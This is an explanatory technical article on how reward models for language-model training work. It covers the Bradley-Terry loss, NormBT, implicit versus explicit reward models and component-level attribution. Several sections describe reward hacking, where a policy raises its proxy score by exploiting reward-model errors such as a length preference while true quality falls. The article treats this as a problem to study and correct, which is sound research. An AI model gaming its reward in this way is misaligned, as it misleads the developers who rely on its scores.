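# How reward models represent good and bad outputs, and how optimisation exploits their errors

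## What a reward model computes and how it is used in training

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers of language models use it as a stand-in for human judgement. They collect comparisons between responses, fit the reward model to them, and then train a second model, called the policy, to generate responses that score highly. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

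Training uses a learned score because many qualities are hard to write down as a rule. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from ChatGPT. The task has no answer key, but a reader can still say which poem is better, and such judgements are enough to train a reward model.

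### From preference pairs to a score

The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The marks can come from human annotators, expert raters, another AI model or an automatic checker. Annotators often rank more than two responses at once. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, they ranked four to nine per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily, so the reward model overfit when OpenAI shuffled them into the data as if they were independent. According to Lambert, OpenAI fixed this by averaging all the pairs from one prompt into a single update.

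The network itself usually starts life as an ordinary language model. Such a model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns them, layer by layer, into vectors of numbers called hidden states. Normally a large matrix converts the last layer's hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary, which gives a prediction of the next token. A reward model replaces that matrix with a single vector of weights. Write h for the final hidden state, w for the weights and b for a constant, and the reward is

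r = w·h + b

The final hidden state is the one at the response's last token, typically an end-of-text marker. These language models process text from left to right, so only the state at the last token can draw on the whole response. The network also produces an output at every earlier token, but *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the standard method ignores those outputs in both training and use.

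The vector w defines the reward direction. Two responses, however different, get the same score if their hidden states differ only at right angles to w. The backbone may well encode that a response contains a factual error, but that information affects the reward only to the extent that it lies along w.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

To fit w and the backbone to preference pairs, developers need a rule that turns two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one output to the other. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It gives each item i a positive strength p_i and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). For example, a judge prefers an item of strength 3 to an item of strength 1 with probability 3/4.

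A network's output can be any number, positive or negative, so the reward model treats it as the logarithm of a strength: p_i = e^(r_i). Substituting this in, and dividing top and bottom by e^(r_i), gives

P(i preferred to j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gap between two scores is thus the log-odds of the preference. A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

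Training looks for the parameters that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the average of

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

A pair with equal scores has a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2, so badly ordered pairs influence training the most. Training usually updates the backbone as well as w, so the hidden states change too. Lambert notes that developers mostly make only one pass over the data, to avoid overfitting.

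The formula is a convenience, and using it doesn't require believing that human values are a single number. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, calls it a local approximation to a complex feedback process. The formula doesn't distinguish near-indifference from strong disagreement. If annotators split 60 to 40 over a pair of responses, the best-fitting gap between their scores is about 0.4, whether everyone found the responses nearly equal or two groups had strong, opposite preferences.

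### A score with no zero point

Adding a constant c to every score doesn't change the gap between two responses, because (r_i + c) − (r_j + c) = r_i − r_j, so the probabilities and the loss don't change either. The constant can differ between prompts, as *From Approximation to Emergence* shows, because the model only compares responses to the same prompt. The term b in the scoring formula is the simplest example. It cancels out of every pair, so the gradient of the loss with respect to b is zero.

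The model therefore learns to order the responses to each prompt. The difference between two scores can be read as the log-odds that one response is preferred to the other, but no particular score separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. A score of 2.3 might belong to the least bad of several terrible answers. Scores may well be roughly comparable across prompts, because one network produces them all, but the loss doesn't require this. Anyone who wants to accept or reject individual responses has to set a threshold using other data.

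This is also why researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, meaning the share in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Adding the same constant to both scores in a pair changes neither the accuracy nor the loss.

### A worked example

Suppose h has just two coordinates, correctness and length, whereas real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of unlabelled ones. Let w = (1.0, 0.3) and b = 0. A good, short answer with h = (2, 1) scores 1.0 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.3. A worse, much longer answer with h = (1, 6) scores 1.0 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.8. The good answer's score minus the worse answer's is −0.5, and σ(−0.5) is 0.38, so the model gives the good answer only a 38% chance of being preferred.

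The model gets this pair wrong even though correctness has by far the larger weight. A coordinate's effect on the ranking depends on its weight multiplied by how much it varies, and length varies by 5 while correctness varies by 1.

The length weight of 0.3 could have arisen because annotators chose the longer answer more often than not, perhaps because longer answers usually contained more of what they wanted. With such data, a positive weight on length lowers the training loss. Training on a pair like this one lowers the weight. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is −(1 − P)(h_chosen − h_rejected), which for this pair is −0.62 × (1, −5). A single gradient step at a learning rate of 0.1 moves w to about (1.06, −0.01), and the good answer's probability rises to 75%. So the error is easy to correct if the data contain enough pairs in which the shorter answer is better, but the length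 weight remains if such pairs are rare.

### How a policy uses the score

The simpler method is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This doesn't change any weights. If developers then fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring responses, the method is called rejection sampling. Lambert reports that successful implementations of rejection sampling have drawn 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt.

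Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy π writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring responses more probable. Since the policy starts out as a competent language model, developers usually charge it for moving away from that starting point, π_ref. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y is a response written by the policy, and the KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses. Its unit is the nat, because the logarithm is the natural one. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and a response that has become ten times as probable as it was adds 2.3 nats to the average each time it comes up. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. Some developers do without the penalty in part of their training: *GLM-5* (2026),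 the technical report on an open-weight model of that name, removes it from the stage devoted to mathematics, science and code in order to speed up learning.

If the policy can take any form, this objective has an exact solution, in which each response has a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r/β). Suppose the two answers from the example are the only options and the starting model is equally likely to write either. The optimal policy then favours the long answer by 1.6 to 1 when β = 1, and by 148 to 1 when β = 0.1, where its KL divergence from the starting model is still only about 0.65 nats. Best-of-n picks the long answer whenever both appear among the samples. Optimisation can therefore turn a mild error in the reward model, a 62 to 38 preference for the long answer, into almost always choosing that answer.

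Neither best-of-n sampling nor policy optimisation needs the reward scale to have a meaningful zero point. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change which of the n outputs ranks highest, and it raises every policy's expected reward by the same amount. It is therefore easy to overlook that the scale has no threshold between good and bad outputs until someone tries to use the same model as a filter, which needs one.

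### Proxy reward, gold reward and reward hacking

The proxy reward is the score that the policy is trained to raise. The gold reward is the standard by which people judge the result. In experiments, it is either human judgement or a larger model used in its place. If the gold reward in the example is correctness alone, the good answer has a proxy reward of 2.3 and a gold reward of 2, and the long answer has a proxy reward of 2.8 and a gold reward of 1. An answer with nothing correct in it and a length of 10 has a proxy reward of 3.0 and a gold reward of 0. A policy that keeps raising its proxy reward will move from the first answer to the second and then to the third.

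Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors instead of producing better outputs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying mismatch in two ways. The first is a "proxy gap", the true objective minus the proxy at a given output. This is slightly awkward for a Bradley-Terry model, because the proxy's offset is arbitrary, which makes the size of the gap at any single output arbitrary too. The second description, which holds up better, is that a proxy is misspecified when it fails to preserve the true objective's ordering of outputs. With enough optimisation against the proxy, a policy may reach overoptimisation, where the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls.

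### Other kinds of reward model

A linear layer trained on pairs is the commonest design, but several relatives do the same job.

| Type | What it returns | Usual training signal | Built-in cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | One number, w·h + b | Preference pairs | No |
| Multi-objective head | A number per attribute, combined by weights | Ratings of each attribute | Only what the rating scale supplies |
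| Implicit reward model | β · log of π(y\|x) / π_ref(y\|x) | Preference pairs | No |
| Generative judge | A written verdict or grade | Prompting, sometimes further training | If the instructions state one |
| Thresholded classifier | A probability, then accept or reject | Responses labelled singly | Yes, once someone sets the threshold |

Solving the exact solution above for r gives the implicit reward model. Its reward is β times the log-ratio of the two probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Any language model paired with a reference model is therefore a reward model of sorts. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit versions of the same six language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on the same pairs with the same loss.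 The implicit versions were less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, which the researchers trace to a heavier reliance on the particular tokens in a response. They did as well as the explicit versions or better when tested on mathematics and code.

The classifier differs from the scalar head mainly in its loss. Each response has its own label, say 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and the network learns to output a probability p = σ(r) by minimising −log p for correct responses and −log(1 − p) for incorrect ones. Adding a constant to every r changes this loss, so training determines the offset. Correctness labels alone are not enough to fix the offset, because a model trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer is still a Bradley-Terry model, as Lambert stresses.

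### Where learned rewards remain in use

For some tasks, a program can score the output by running the code or comparing the final answer with a known one. Developers call this approach training with verifiable rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that such scoring rules have no learned parameters but work only where the ground truth is unambiguous. Learned rewards cover many of the other tasks. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a single reinforcement-learning stage that sends each sample to either a verifier or a reward model, depending on the task it came from. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) makes a similar division, but reports that for science and mathematics problems, which have right answers, a model-based verifier outperformed a plain answer-matching program by 2.0% on average.

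There is less agreement on whether the learned part should still be a scalar head. *GLM-5* combines rules, outcome reward models and generative judges for general conversation, writing, role-play and translation. It explains that outcome models give low-variance signals and train efficiently but are easier to hack, while judges are harder to hack but give noisier scores. It reports no measurements to support this explanation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops scalar reward models altogether. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy itself grades responses against written rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its writing and its grading. Lambert, however, observes that generative judges tend to score below existing reward models on the standard tests. Both sides could be right, since a judge may be less accurate on a fixed set of pairs but harder for a policy to exploit during training.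 A judge that shares its weights with the policy also seems likely to share some of its blind spots, and Wang and colleagues raise this concern about evaluators and policies that develop together.

Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex models, including ChatGPT and Claude, have not released full details of their training, and outsiders cannot inspect their reward models. Most of the published evidence on what happens inside a reward model therefore comes from open-weight networks of roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters, and it is unclear how far that evidence applies to closed reward models.

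## Choosing a training objective and what it does to the representation

The Bradley-Terry loss weights every preference pair equally in the average, but some pairs change the network far more than others. The size of the change depends on how badly the model ranks the pair, which is what a developer would want, but also on how far apart the two responses' hidden states are. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) derived the dependence on distance and proposed a correction for it.

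### Two factors in the gradient

Let d be the score gap r_chosen − r_rejected. The loss is −log σ(d), and its derivative with respect to d is −(1 − σ(d)). Here 1 − σ(d) is the prediction error, the probability the model assigns to the rejected response being preferred. It is near 1 for a badly misranked pair, 0.5 for a tie, and near 0 for a pair ranked correctly by a wide margin.

Since the constant b cancels, d = w·(h_chosen − h_rejected). This gives the gradient with respect to w from the worked example, −(1 − σ(d))(h_chosen − h_rejected), whose length is

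‖∇_w L‖ = (1 − σ(d)) · ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖

So at the linear head, the size of an update is exactly the prediction error times the distance between the two hidden states.

The backbone is messier. Let J be the matrix that records how much each coordinate of a hidden state changes when each backbone weight changes (the Jacobian). The chain rule gives a backbone gradient of −(1 − σ(d))(J_chosen − J_rejected)ᵀw, in which the distance doesn't appear at all. To bring it back, Xie and colleagues assume that the backbone is smooth, in the sense that ‖J_chosen − J_rejected‖ is at most some constant K times the distance. Then

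‖∇_backbone L‖ ≤ (1 − σ(d)) · ‖w‖ · K · ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖

This upper bound rules out a large backbone update from a close pair, but a distant pair could still produce a small one. The assumption also isn't obviously true, because two differently worded responses might reach nearly the same final state by different routes through the network, in which case their Jacobians could differ.

The evidence for the backbone is therefore empirical. Xie and colleagues measured the correlation between the distance and the size of the gradient of d with respect to all the parameters. It was 0.93 for gemma-2b-it, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. For Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it started at 0.68 and rose to 0.93 during training. Some of this correlation is guaranteed, because the head's share of the gradient is the distance itself. But within groups of pairs that had nearly the same prediction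 error, the gradient still grew with the distance.

The imbalance varies by subject. RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, sorts its preference pairs into Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. The Reasoning pairs had the closest hidden states and the smallest gradients, which makes sense because a pair may consist of two programs that differ by one character. In one example, a function for finding the largest prime factor of n checks whether n is prime when it should check the candidate factor j. A safety pair, by contrast, might contain a refusal and a response that complies with a harmful request, which have hardly a sentence in common.

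### NormBT

Suppose the model misranks two pairs by 1 point each, so the prediction error is 0.73 for both. The hidden states are 4 apart in the first pair and 0.5 apart in the second. (A 1-point gap at a distance of 0.5 requires w to have a length of at least 2.) The head updates have lengths of 0.73 × 4 = 2.92 and 0.73 × 0.5 = 0.37, so the first pair moves the head eight times as far even though the prediction error is the same.

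NormBT, the correction that Xie and colleagues propose, multiplies each pair's loss by

μ / ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖

where μ is a running mean of the distances in recent batches. Training treats this weight as a constant, so the network can't lower its loss by pushing hidden states apart merely to shrink the weight. With μ = 2, the weights in the example are 0.5 and 4, and both updates come out at 1.46.

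Updates of equal length still change the two pairs' score gaps by different amounts. A step at the head changes a pair's score gap by the learning rate times the update's length times the distance between the pair's hidden states. Under the plain loss, the gap changes by 11.7 times the learning rate for the distant pair and 0.18 times for the close one, a ratio of 64 to 1. Under NormBT, the figures are 5.8 and 0.73, a ratio of 8 to 1. The close pair remains harder to fix until the backbone learns to separate its hidden states.

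Xie and colleagues trained all parameters of both backbones above for one pass over each of two datasets of 80,000 pairs. One was a random subset of Unified-Feedback, which pools several public collections. The other was Skywork-Reward-Preference, a smaller curated set whose makers had removed overlaps with RewardBench. The table gives percentage accuracy on RewardBench.

| Backbone, training data | Reasoning: plain loss | Reasoning: NormBT | Average: plain loss | Average: NormBT |
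|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.41 | 80.71 | 72.25 | 73.57 |
| Llama 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.70 | 76.93 | 74.70 | 76.96 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.46 | 80.71 | 78.63 | 80.12 |
| Llama 3B, Skywork | 67.05 | 74.60 | 80.31 | 81.48 |

(For the plain loss in the second row, Xie and colleagues print an average of 75.24. The four category scores they list average 74.70.)

The gain in Reasoning is about 5 points on average, and the other categories barely change. A repeat with five random seeds and half the data gave +5.16 (±2.13) on Reasoning and +1.46 (±0.61) overall. If those are standard errors, as in the accompanying plot, the overall difference between two single runs would vary by about 1.4 points by chance. That is as large as most of the gains in the last two columns. The result is believable because all four settings and the repeat agree, and because the extra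 correct answers are concentrated among the closest pairs, as expected from the derivation.

NormBT's gains on harder tests were modest. RM-Bench tests fine distinctions and should therefore suit NormBT, but overall accuracy rose only from 57.87% to 58.98%. On RewardBench-2, it rose from 30.08% to 34.17%. In best-of-n sampling with up to 402 responses per prompt, NormBT picked responses that a 7-billion-parameter gold model scored higher, but that gold model was trained on the full Unified-Feedback collection. Xie and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning against the new reward models.

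The NormBT experiments also used plain stochastic gradient descent with momentum, whereas many developers use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients. Adam cancels changes in the overall scale of the loss but not differences in the relative weights of pairs in the same batch, so the bias probably remains. It is less clear how much NormBT would help with Adam.

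### When distant pairs deserve their weight

NormBT gives more weight to pairs whose hidden states are close together. This helps when the pair has a clear right answer that the backbone hasn't yet learned to represent. But the responses may instead be near-duplicates that the annotator chose between almost at random. If the mean distance is 2, a pair at distance 0.05 gets a weight of 40. When its label is noise, the model has nothing to learn from the pair except that one label, so the prediction error stays around a half and the pair keeps its full influence on training. The plain loss gives close pairs little influence, which happens to filter out this kind of noise.

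Xie and colleagues acknowledge the danger but argue that it was small in their data because the pairs were mostly curated or annotated by people, and because they dropped pairs with identical ratings. A developer using raw crowdsourced comparisons has more reason to worry.

NormBT also shrinks the updates from distant pairs, some of which may be the only evidence against a misplaced preference, such as one for length. In the earlier example of a short, good answer and a long, worse one, a single plain gradient step cancelled the weight on length. The two hidden states are 5.1 apart, almost entirely because of length, so NormBT with a mean distance of 2 would multiply that step by 0.39. The length weight would then still be 0.18, and the good answer's probability would reach only 53% instead of 75%. However, the pairs that produced the preference for length are also distant, so NormBT shrinks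 their updates too. The net effect depends on the mix of pairs, and an overall accuracy score doesn't separate the two effects.

Safety is the other category where NormBT might do damage, because refusals and compliant answers lie far apart. With NormBT, Llama trained on the Skywork data lost about one point on Safety (89.86% to 88.78%) and two on Chat. The same backbone trained on Unified-Feedback gained 2.5 points on Safety, and over the five seeds the change was −0.16 (±0.49). These results show no consistent damage, but anyone training a reward model mainly to enforce refusals has little to gain from NormBT and should check Safety separately.

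### Margins and label smoothing

Two older modifications change the prediction error but not the distance factor. The first, a margin loss, can be used when the data include ratings of the two responses. It requires a larger score gap when the ratings differ more. The loss is −log σ(d − m), where m is the difference in rating. Suppose the model ranks a pair correctly by 1 point. The prediction error is 0.27 under the plain loss but 0.73 with a margin of 2, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. The second modification multiplies the pair's plain loss by m instead.

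Label smoothing treats each label as correct with probability 1 − α. The error factor becomes 1 − σ(d) − α. With α = 0.1, it reaches zero at a gap of d = 2.2 and is negative for larger gaps, so training shrinks them. Label smoothing also subtracts 0.1 from the error factor of a misranked close pair, whose update was already small.

Xie and colleagues compared these losses on Unified-Feedback. With Gemma, the RewardBench averages were 71.23% for the inner margin, 72.53% for the outer margin and 69.95% for label smoothing, against 72.25% for the plain loss and 73.57% for NormBT. With Llama, all three variants scored within about half a point of the plain loss. These are single runs, so differences of about a point mean little. Neither margins nor smoothing clearly improved on the plain loss, and the inner margin lowered Reasoning accuracy on both backbones. Xie and colleagues suggest noisy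 ratings as a possible cause.

NormBT can also be combined with label smoothing or a margin. Adding it to label smoothing raised the Gemma average from 69.95% to 73.46%, just below NormBT alone, and adding it to either margin version raised the average by about a point.

Clipping large gradients, a simpler remedy, raised Reasoning accuracy from 75.41% to 77.96%, about half of NormBT's gain. Dividing by the raw distance without the running mean gave an average of 67.78%, well below the plain loss. The typical distance changes a great deal during training, and without the running mean the effective learning rate changes with it.

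The losses also differ in whether the best-fitting score gap between two responses is still the log-odds of the split among annotators. With NormBT it is, because NormBT gives a pair the same weight whichever response the annotator chose. Smoothing shrinks the gaps and an inner margin widens them, so anyone who converts scores to probabilities would have to correct for either change.

### How one pair changes the scores of other responses

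The vector h_chosen − h_rejected also determines what a lesson learned from one pair does to responses outside that pair. Suppose training updates only the head. A step on one pair changes the score of any other response, with hidden state h, by

Δr = η · (1 − σ(d)) · h·(h_chosen − h_rejected)

where η is the learning rate. A response gains if its hidden state lines up better with the chosen response than with the rejected one, whatever words it contains. Language models tend to give similar hidden states to texts with similar meanings, so a lesson about one wording carries over to others.

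Razin and colleagues use this formula to explain why implicit reward models, whose score is β times a log-ratio of probabilities, behave differently after the same training. An implicit model learns through the matrix that turns hidden states into token probabilities, and that matrix has a separate row for each token.

For example, suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, "sure" 0.3, "no" 0.2 and "nope" 0.1. In the training pair, "yes" is chosen and "no" is rejected. A gradient step raises the raw score of "yes" by one small unit, lowers that of "no" by one unit and leaves the other scores unchanged. Because the probabilities must still add up to 1, every token's log-probability also falls by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 units. The net changes in log-probability are +0.8 for "yes", −1.2 for "no", and −0.2 for both "sure" and "nope".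 The step teaches the model nothing about whether "sure" is better than "nope", and it lowers the reward of "sure" even though "sure" means the same as the chosen answer.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version for single-token responses with a frozen backbone. On response tokens that never occur in the training pairs, the implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50%, however good the hidden states are. An explicit model can be much more accurate on these tokens because it relies on the hidden states. For longer responses, the change in an implicit reward is a sum over all pairs of token positions, one from the new response and one from a training response. A term has the same sign as in the explicit case when the two tokens match, but the sign tends to flip when they differ and each would have been plausible in the other's place, as with synonyms.

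In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues trained four small models on 80 prompts, with chosen responses such as "A truthful reply is yes" and rejected ones such as "My judgement: no". Both explicit and implicit reward models ranked the original wordings perfectly. On new wordings such as "My response would be certainly", explicit models were still 100% accurate, but implicit models were only about 2% accurate, which means they almost always ranked the wrong response higher. The choice of phrases may have contributed, since the new agreeing responses begin with "My", as half of the original rejected ones do. Relying on that word would still be relying on a token-level cue, but the overlap suggests that the near-total reversal is particular to this test.

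### Verifying without being able to generate

A competing explanation for the weakness of implicit models is that their task is harder. Raising the reward of a correct response means raising its probability, so an implicit model apparently has to learn to produce correct answers, while an explicit model only has to recognise them.

The argument fails because the reward depends on a ratio of probabilities. If a correct answer's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, its reward rises a lot, but the model will still almost never write it. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can separate correct from incorrect responses by a margin δ while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). That factor is constant but can be large. With their β of 0.01, a margin of 0.1 already allows a factor of 22,000, so the experiment is more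 persuasive than the theorem.

The experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every vertex of a graph exactly once. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. Each prompt described a graph, typically with 10 vertices. The chosen response was a valid cycle, and the rejected one was an ordering of the vertices that didn't form a cycle. After training on 1,000 such pairs with Pythia-1B, a small open model, the explicit reward model reached an accuracy of 0.980 on new graphs and the implicit one reached 0.993. The implicit model didn't generate a single correct cycle for any training or test graph. Razin and colleagues sampled only one answer per graph, so they could have missed a success rate of a fraction of a percent, but that would still be far below the model's 99% accuracy in ranking.

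Two smaller differences between explicit and implicit reward models don't explain the gap either. An explicit model that averages the hidden states of all the response's tokens behaved like the ordinary one, and dropping the reference model from the implicit reward didn't remove the gap.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

For their main comparison of six language models, Razin and colleagues used 2,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat comparisons. The test sets had 200 pairs each. The table gives the average accuracy.

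| Test set | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, unseen pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| The same, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| The same, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

Explicit models lost 6.5 points on the paraphrases, about the same as the implicit models. Their advantage over the implicit models on paraphrases was roughly the same as on unseen pairs in the original wording. Razin and colleagues interpret the unseen pairs as a mild form of the same problem, because new responses to similar prompts use different words.

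The difference is clearer when the models are trained on mathematics. After training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions, explicit and implicit models both scored 97% on unseen pairs from the same source. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit models 51.5%.

Oddly, training on mathematics left implicit models worse at judging mathematics than training on chat did. The table shows that those trained on chat reached 73.7% on the same test. Most likely, the models trained on mathematics had learned to rely on tokens that separate right from wrong only in RewardMATH, but Razin and colleagues don't test this directly. They also don't explain why implicit models did better on code in both settings (74.0% against 60.4% after training on mathematics). They expect there are other causes besides reliance on tokens,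 but leave the question open.

Earlier work had suggested that explicit reward models generalise better than implicit ones beyond the training data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the two on chat, web-based question answering and summarisation, using three backbone models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. On data similar to the training data, the two performed about equally, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate over 90% of the time, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

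The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Lin and colleagues left code and reasoning to future work, and the implicit models later did well on both. In both studies, the explicit models do better than the implicit ones when the data shifts from one kind of ordinary prose to another. The studies disagree about unseen pairs from the training source. The amount of data may explain this, since 2,000 pairs cover few of the wordings in a test set, but this is a guess.

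### Protecting the hidden states during training

If an explicit reward model generalises through its hidden states, then changes to those states during reward training can affect how well it generalises. The preference data are tiny compared with the backbone's pretraining text, and the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't stop the backbone from discarding distinctions that aren't needed to fit those data. According to Xie and colleagues, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that regularising the hidden states helps a reward model generalise under distribution shift.

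*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method for chatbots that play fictional characters. The network keeps its next-token head next to the reward head, and training adds a multiple of the ordinary language-modelling loss to the reward loss. Both heads use the same hidden states, so the backbone has to preserve what it needs for writing in character while it learns to score.

Keeping the language model intact also provides a margin without ratings. Fang and colleagues set m to the language-modelling loss on the rejected response minus the loss on the chosen one. If the chosen text is more probable under the language model, m is positive and the reward head must produce a wider gap between the two rewards. A smaller gap is enough when the rejected text is more probable, because m is then negative. When the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point higher, for example,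 the prediction error is 0.73 if m is 2 and 0.05 if m is −2.

This is nearly the opposite of NormBT's approach. Fang and colleagues treat a label as doubtful when the language model disagrees with the annotator, whereas Xie and colleagues treat a pair that the network can't tell apart as one it still has to learn. Each view suits its own data. Annotators will often disagree about which of three replies best fits a brooding cartoon ninja, because that is a matter of taste, whereas the question of whether a program tests the right variable has a correct answer. A practical problem is that the formula as written sums the language-modelling loss over tokens, so a long rejected response raises the margin through its length alone. Averaging over tokens would avoid that.

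Fang and colleagues report that their reward model, built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, ranked role-playing responses 13% better than a model trained with the plain loss. But the full method also labels and rewrites extra training pairs from a pool of 20,000 unlabelled samples, so we can't credit the 13% to the protected hidden states.

Another regulariser, from Hong and colleagues (2025), pushes the rewards in each batch towards a sum of zero, which restrains extreme scores. In tests by Xie and colleagues, it barely changed Gemma's RewardBench average (72.23% against 72.25%). In contrast to ChARM, the information-bottleneck objective trains the network to discard information that doesn't help predict the preference.

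### Judges that answer yes or no

The same analysis applies to a simple type of generative judge. Its input is the prompt and the response, followed by a question such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the reward is the probability it assigns to "Yes". Training raises that probability for chosen responses and raises the probability of "No" for rejected ones.

Such a judge computes its reward from token probabilities, as implicit models do, but it avoids their weakness because it uses the same two tokens for every response. The response's own words affect the score only through the hidden state at the point where the judge answers, just as in an explicit model. The accuracies Razin and colleagues measured fit this explanation. Judges trained on UltraFeedback scored 71.4% on unseen pairs and 66.7% on paraphrases. Judges trained on mathematics scored 91.8% on RewardBench's mathematics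 pairs, where implicit models were at chance. Like explicit models, judges did poorly when the subject changed, scoring 49.7% on those same mathematics pairs after training on chat.

These judges answered without writing out any reasoning first. A judge that reasons before answering writes its own text between the response and the verdict, and could well behave differently.

### What speaks for each choice

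For a reward model that will guide reinforcement learning, the evidence favours an explicit head or a judge. A policy keeps producing new phrasings as it trains, and implicit models do worst when phrasing changes. Explicit models also score the two responses in a pair further apart, relative to the overall spread of their scores. Razin and colleagues cite earlier proofs that very small differences in reward slow policy training.

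There is a little direct evidence of the effect on a policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs by applying the Bradley-Terry loss to its implicit reward, so the trained policy is also an implicit reward model. In iterative DPO, the policy writes new responses, a reward model ranks them, and the policy trains on the ranked responses. Lin and colleagues did this with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and measured its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark. The first round of DPO raised the win rate from 5.88% to 10.09%. Two more rounds raised it to 13.86% with an explicit reward model and 11.13% with the policy's own implicit one.

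The implicit model's advantage is that it needs no extra training once DPO has produced a policy. It is a reasonable choice for ranking a fixed set of responses worded like the training data. Its results on code also make it worth testing for code tasks, even when an explicit model is available.

Plain Bradley-Terry loss is the safer default for noisy comparisons, and NormBT is worth trying when careful annotators have labelled many pairs that differ in one decisive detail. NormBT adds almost no computation because the forward pass already produces the hidden states it uses. Adding a margin makes sense only when the developer has ratings they trust. Label smoothing mainly guards against mislabelled pairs and overconfident scores, and the results with Gemma suggest combining it with NormBT if the data contain many close pairs. Reweighting existing pairs cannot remove a memorised shortcut that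 every relevant pair supports. Removing it requires different pairs, which developers can collect by hand or generate through adversarial retraining.

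## Locating the reward signal inside the network

After training, a developer who suspects a shortcut may want to know which parts of the network raise or lower the score. This is easier in a reward model than in an ordinary language model, because a reward model has only one output to explain and the developer already knows the reward direction w. The developer usually splits the score into contributions from each part, tracks the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses from layer to layer, and then alters the parts that seem most important to see whether the score changes.

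In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) packaged these steps as an open-source library and applied them to two open 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM. Nadaf used about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. The paper is a single-author preprint from April 2026, and no independent group seems to have repeated its measurements.

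### Splitting the score into contributions

Both models have 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, and each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Each sublayer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. At the last token, the total is

s = e + (a_0 + m_0) + (a_1 + m_1) + … + (a_31 + m_31)

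where e is the token's initial vector, and a and m are the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers. Taking the dot product of each term with w turns these 65 vectors into 65 numbers. The chosen response's number minus the rejected response's number is that component's contribution to the score gap. Nadaf calls this component attribution. The constant b cancels, and so does e if both responses end with the same marker.

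There is one complication. Models of this type rescale the residual stream before the reward head, so the final hidden state isn't quite s. Coordinate i of the final hidden state is g_i · s_i / ρ, where g_i is a learned gain and ρ is the root mean square of the coordinates of s. The score is therefore

r = (1/ρ) · Σ w_i g_i s_i + b

The score still splits exactly into 65 contributions if the developer multiplies w by the gains and divides by each response's own ρ. Nadaf leaves this rescaling out of the projections. The preprint also describes a check that the contributions add up to the model's own score to floating-point precision, but they can only do so if the projections include the rescaling.

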